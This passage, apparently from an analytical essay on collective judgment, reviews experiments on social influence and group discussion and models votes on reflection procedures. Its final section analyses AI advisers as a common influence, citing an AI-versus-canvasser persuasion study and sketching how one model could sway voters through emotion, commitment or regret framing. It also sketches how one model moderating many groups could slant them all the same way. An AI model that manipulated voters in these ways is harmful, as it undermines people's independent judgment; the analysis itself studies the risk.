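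In the same study, participants chose which of several values would be wise to apply to their question. Some of these values came from people who had answered a different question. Participants chose values written for their own question 38.2 percent of the time and values written for another question 38.3 percent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize to new situations. We would expect the same result if participants approved of attractive wording without thinking much about whether it suited the question.

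The researchers also looked for signs that values held by people with relevant experience rise in the ranking. They found 60 conversations in which a participant said that she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy," appeared in 22 percent of them, or about 13. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value climbed in the PageRank ordering but fell slightly in a simple count of the same participants' votes. The PageRank result is promising for anyone who wants experience to count without choosing the experts in advance. But it covers only one value, and it is promising only if the value most common among experienced people is the wise one to rank highest.

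In the study, each participant saw her own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that they had judged less wise, and 89 percent agreed that their own value was in a fair position. About 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The process also scored higher on questions about trust and representation than two deliberations that the researchers ran on Pol.is, an online tool where people submit statements and vote on one another's.

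This is good evidence that people can find such a process acceptable, which matters for a vote, since everyone has to live with the result, but it doesn't show that the winning values were the right ones. Participants may have accepted where their value ranked because they had seen how the process worked and felt it had taken them seriously. They might have said the same if the process had ranked the two neighboring values in the opposite order.

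More capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so the study mainly shows what was possible in early 2024. Newer models may be better at drawing out what a person cares about, but they may also write more persuasive stories, which would make it more important to test stories in both directions. When the paper appeared, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger graph and did not yet know whether users would prefer it. Even a strong preference would show only that people liked the model's advice. A girl deciding about an abortion might like advice that confirmed what she already thought, then regret following it ten years later.

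## Experiments on discussion, shared sources and group accuracy

Before voting on private study and group discussion, people would talk to one another and consult many of the same sources. Experiments can directly measure whether this makes groups more accurate only when the questions have known answers, such as how many candies are in a jar, so most of the evidence comes from puzzles and guessing games rather than questions about values.

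### When people see one another's guesses

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students at ETH Zürich, in sessions of 12. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and could not talk to the others, so persuasion played no part. The students estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They estimated each quantity five times and earned money for coming close. For two of the quantities they learned nothing about the others' estimates, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates.

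When students could see the others' estimates, their own moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Suppose a minister asks 12 advisers how many murders there were, and the true number is 198. If their answers range from 50 to 400, she knows to be careful, but if they have talked and now all say between 120 and 160, she may rule out the true number.

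Lorenz and colleagues describe this as undermining the wisdom of crowds, which is a little too strong. Diversity fell sharply while the group's error hardly changed, so by the diversity prediction theorem the students' own estimates must have become more accurate on average. The harm was that the students' agreement and confidence became worse guides to how far to trust their estimates.

Citizens who follow opinion polls during a campaign receive much the same kind of information. If 75 percent of them vote for group discussion and feel sure about it, that is weaker evidence than the same result among people who had never seen a poll.

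### Who changes their mind

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker 2018) describes a larger experiment, previously published in Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Most belonged to networks of 40. They answered each question three times, and between rounds they saw the average estimate of the people they were linked to. In decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of links, while in centralized networks, one randomly chosen person had many more than anyone else. A control group answered three times without seeing anyone else's estimates.

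In the decentralized networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 percent and the average individual error by 23 percent. Unlike in Zürich, the group estimates also improved. The error of the average estimate fell by 10 percent and that of the median, the middle estimate, by 12 percent. In the control group, individual errors fell by only 3 percent, and the group estimates did not improve significantly.

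The average improved because the people who were furthest from the truth changed their estimates most, even after accounting for how far their estimates were from the ones they saw. Suppose that a jar holds 100 candies. One woman guesses 90 and two men guess 60, so the average is 70. Each then combines their own guess with the average of the other two. If everyone weights the two numbers equally, the guesses become 75, 67.5 and 67.5, and the average is still 70. If the woman gives her own guess a weight of 0.8 and the men give theirs only 0.4, the guesses become 84, 69 and 69, and the average rises to 74. The group becomes more accurate because the person with the best guess changes hers least. If the jar had held 60 candies, the same weights would have made the group less accurate.

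Discussion before a vote on idealization would help in this way only if the better judges of reflection procedures were also less likely to change their minds. People guessing the number of candies may have some sense of how good their guess is, but it is much less clear that they have one about procedures they have never been through. Someone may refuse to change her mind because she has thought carefully about private study, or because she hates admitting mistakes. Someone who is right may give in because she is tired of arguing.

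The centralized networks did not reliably become more accurate. The error of the average fell by 43 percent when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away. The group's accuracy depended on one person's estimate, as it does in jury models with opinion leaders. The people at the center had no special authority and did not know they were at the center.

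Network structure doesn't explain why the decentralized groups improved while the students in Zürich did not, because those students were all equally connected too. Becker argues that the Zürich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size, and he supports this with simulations based on its data. That is plausible, since Lorenz and colleagues also noticed a slight fall in the groups' error. In both experiments, seeing other people's estimates reduced diversity and improved individual accuracy. The main disagreement is over whether the groups' small gain was real.

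Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in total, including those by Lorenz and Becker, and found that whether equal influence is best depends on people's first estimates. Equal influence does better when guesses are more evenly spread, but when a few are enormous, it often helps to give one randomly chosen person extra influence, because that person probably didn't make one of the enormous guesses. In Zürich, for example, a few such guesses raised the average estimate of registered assaults to about 135,000, when the true number was 9,272.

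This argument for concentrated influence doesn't apply to a ballot with two options. A voter who wildly overrates group discussion still adds only one vote to its total, so a few extreme opinions can't pull the result away from everyone else's. Depending on one central person is still dangerous, however.

### Small groups that can argue

People in the experiments above exchanged only numbers, but Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people argue in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. They ran their experiment from the stage of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, with 5,180 participants. Working alone, participants first answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, they answered all eight again on their own.

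The main analysis covers the 280 groups that returned complete answers. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Individuals' errors were also about 31 percent smaller after discussion. On questions the groups had not discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent, so answering again does not by itself explain the gain.

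Four groups could beat 1,400 people because averaging that many estimates removes nearly all the error that varies from person to person but leaves the error that people share, such as a common tendency to guess too low. The groups' agreed answers contained less of this shared error than the averages of their members' first estimates, although the statistical evidence on this point is weaker than on the others. In jury theorems, too, extra voters can't overcome a misleading influence that affects everyone, but discussion may sometimes weaken such an influence.

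Discussion made estimates more alike within each group but more different between groups. Averaging revised estimates from people who had all been in different groups therefore gave 26 percent less error than averaging the same number of estimates from fewer groups.

The groups do not seem to have used a simple rule. Navajas and colleagues tested seven, such as adopting the most confident member's answer or taking the median, and none was as accurate as the groups. In a follow-up experiment, 100 students rated how their groups had reached agreement, and they gave the highest average rating, 7.7 out of 10, to "We shared arguments and reasoned together". People may describe their own reasoning too favorably, but these ratings are consistent with the first result.

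Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested larger groups at a science festival in France. Their 1,958 participants sat in 33 groups of nearly 60 people on average. Everyone worked on a problem alone for five minutes and then discussed it with the people in neighboring seats. In one puzzle, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at John, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried John, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. The tempting wrong answer is that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

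For logical and mathematical problems like this one, discussion improved both individual answers and the group's combined answer. For factual questions, such as the number of elevators in the Empire State Building, individual answers improved, and the combined answer improved or stayed about as accurate.

Mercier and Claidière also describe an earlier experiment with groups of 11 to 25 people, which resembles a vote more closely. A majority supported the correct answer in only 3 of 12 groups after people had thought alone, but in all 12 after discussion. Discussion can therefore correct a group in which most people start out wrong. But in these problems, one person can demonstrate the solution to another. Anyone who hears the explanation about Linda can check it for herself, even if she was sure of the wrong answer. Nobody has a comparable demonstration that private study is better than group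 discussion.

### From better estimates to better votes

Most of these experiments measured the accuracy of an average, but an electorate chooses by majority. Suppose group discussion is the better procedure if a year of it corrects at least 20 of a person's mistaken beliefs, and it actually corrects 25. Five voters estimate 10, 12, 15, 18 and 70. Their average is 25, but four estimates are below 20, so discussion loses four votes to one. If the five talk before voting and all settle on 22, their average becomes less accurate but they all vote correctly. If they settle on 19, they all vote for the wrong procedure.

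In a vote of this kind the majority follows the median estimate, so Becker's result about the median is more relevant than results about averages. On his account, the median can improve when most people guess too low and a few guess much too high, because exchanging estimates pulls the median up towards the average. This helps only if the average is closer to the truth, as it was for the five voters at the start. The result is also about quantities, and voters have to judge more than the number of corrected beliefs.

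The experiment in Buenos Aires suggests holding many separate discussions before the vote instead of one national discussion. Suppose a discussion goes well with probability 0.7, and each participant votes correctly with probability 0.6 after a good discussion and 0.4 after a bad one. If the whole country follows one discussion, the majority will be right 70 percent of the time. Suppose instead that 10,000 people meet in 2,000 groups of five, and each group's discussion goes well or badly independently of the others. About 1,400 discussions will go well and 600 badly, so the expected share of correct votes is 54 percent. The standard deviation is about half a percentage point, so the majority will almost certainly be right.

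The average voter is equally competent in both cases. Splitting people up helps because different groups make different mistakes, and it stops helping if they all make the same one. Suppose the organizers give every group the same briefing, and 20 percent of the time it is so misleading that only 30 percent of discussions go well. The expected share of correct votes is then 46 percent. The majority will be wrong whenever the briefing is misleading, so it can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, however many groups meet.

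Separate groups also spread knowledge poorly. If one person in a thousand knows something important about reflection, only about ten of the 10,000 participants know it, so at most about ten groups will hear it. A national discussion could pass it on to everyone. Organizers could get some of both benefits by letting the groups meet separately and then publishing their arguments. But publication would be a common influence, and whoever selected and summarized the arguments would have great power over the vote.

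### Questions without an answer key

Mercier and Claidière also gave some of their groups ethical questions, such as how much compensation to award someone who has lost a little finger at work. They did not expect discussion to change these answers systematically, and used the questions as a comparison for the logical and factual ones. There was no correct amount to check the answers against, so they could observe whether people changed their minds but not whether their judgment improved.

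Lorenz and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, in which people downloaded songs from an artificial music market, that suggests what can happen when there is no known answer. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, almost any song of average quality could become a hit. If opinions about reflection form the way opinions about music do, two countries whose citizens started with the same views and heard the same arguments could still choose different procedures by large majorities, one private study and the other group discussion. If the same procedure were correct for both, at least one country would have chosen wrongly.

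Political scientists often use deliberative polls to study discussion of public questions. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together to discuss an issue with moderators and balanced briefing materials, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same surveys but does not join the discussions. If the participants' opinions change and the control group's do not, the event probably caused the change.

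Even a perfectly run poll of this kind would not show whether the participants had become more competent. Suppose support for the group discussion procedure rises from 45 to 60 percent among participants and stays at 45 percent in the control group. If discussion is the correct procedure, the participants' average competence has risen from 0.45 to 0.60, but if private study is correct, the same result means that it has fallen from 0.55 to 0.40.

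Less disagreement between political camps would not show that voters had become more competent. Suppose the sample contains equal numbers from two parties. Before the experiment, 80 percent of one party and 20 percent of the other favor discussion as the reflection procedure. Afterwards, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. The parties now disagree much less, which may make the outcome easier for them to accept. But half of all participants favor discussion both before and after, so their average competence stays at exactly one half, whichever procedure is correct.

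A deliberative poll could measure participants' competence on related factual questions, such as how many people drop out of long discussions or how often participants in earlier trials corrected false beliefs. If people who learned more also changed their votes more, that would be some evidence that information influenced their votes, though not that they weighed it correctly.

The experiments on factual questions therefore don't show that discussion before the vote would make people better judges of reflection procedures. In those experiments, discussion helped when accurate people kept their answers or when somebody could explain an answer that others could check. Researchers would need to show that something similar happens with values. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where it is easy to tell whether a group is right.

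The experiments also don't show that group discussion should win the vote, although its campaigners could truthfully say that groups in Buenos Aires beat people answering alone. People there had 20 seconds to answer each question alone, whereas private study means years of well-informed reflection. A minute of talk about the number of goals in a World Cup is also too short to test one of the main risks of long discussion, which is that people wear down a colleague's religious convictions.

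### One adviser for everyone

AI systems could now become a stronger common cause than any newspaper, because a single model can hold separate conversations with millions of voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment comparing AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 persuasive conversations during their career. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). AI also out-persuaded laypeople and elite competitive debaters in other experiments in the series.

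These figures measure how far people moved, but not whether they moved towards the truth. A further experiment, on real donations to charity, considered seven ways a conversation might lead people to give. Two involved giving information, about the issue and about what a donation would achieve. The others included stirring emotions, getting people to commit step by step, and making them anticipate regret. A skilled adviser could use any of these last three to move voters towards private study or group discussion, regardless of which is better.

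A rough calculation, which treats attitude shifts as if they were changes in votes, shows why the difference between 7 and 13 points could matter. Suppose 55 percent of voters would choose the correct procedure without advice, and half the electorate talks to an adviser who favors the wrong one. If the adviser changes the votes of 7 percent of the people it talks to, the share choosing correctly falls to 51.5 percent, and the correct procedure still wins. If it changes the votes of 13 percent, the share falls to 48.5 percent and the wrong procedure wins.

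An adviser that is usually right can also make the electorate less reliable. Suppose each voter in a large electorate has an independent 55 percent chance of choosing the correct procedure. The majority will then almost certainly be right. Now suppose all the voters consult the same AI model, which recommends the correct procedure 70 percent of the time and shifts the vote by 13 points towards whatever it recommends. When the recommendation is correct, 68 percent vote correctly, and when it is wrong, only 42 percent do. Consulting the model is sensible for each voter, because it raises her own chance of being right to about 60 percent, but the majority is now right only 70 percent of the time.

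Varied advisers would do much less harm. Suppose instead that voters divide equally among three models, each right 70 percent of the time, whose errors are independent. If two models are wrong, the third offsets one of them, so the total vote shifts only about 4 points toward the wrong procedure and a little under 51 percent still vote correctly. The wrong procedure wins only when all three models are wrong, which happens about 3 percent of the time.

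| Advisers | Majority correct in a large electorate |
|---|---|
| None | Almost always |
| One model used by everyone | 70% |
| Three models that are all wrong together 20% of the time | 80% |
| Three models with independent errors | 97% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the fourth. Several chatbots may run on the same underlying model, and developers train different models on much of the same text. An electorate with three popular chatbots may therefore have little more protection than one with a single popular chatbot.

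Researchers can look for shared errors by giving models multiple-choice questions with known answers. If each question has three equally tempting wrong options, two models whose errors are unrelated should choose the same wrong option about a third of the time when both are wrong. Much more frequent agreement would suggest a shared source of error, although some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. This test does not work for the ballot on reflection, because the right answer is not known. If three models all recommend group discussion, they may have recognized the better procedure, or they may have learned the same preference from the same books and websites.

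AI could also influence discussions that organizers meant to keep independent. A single model might moderate thousands of small groups, supply their facts and summarize their arguments. If it always describes private study as lonely and group discussion as open-minded, the groups will all lean toward group discussion, even without hearing from one another. The moral graph study also relied on a single model to interview participants and write the stories they judged.

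Organizers could detect this kind of influence by randomly assigning different models to moderate the groups. Suppose 60 percent of people in groups moderated by one model vote for discussion, but only 45 percent do in groups moderated by another. With enough groups, chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference, so most of it must come from the moderators. Organizers would then know that the vote depended heavily on the choice of model, but not which model had misled its groups. They would also miss any bias the two models share, because it would affect both sets of groups equally.
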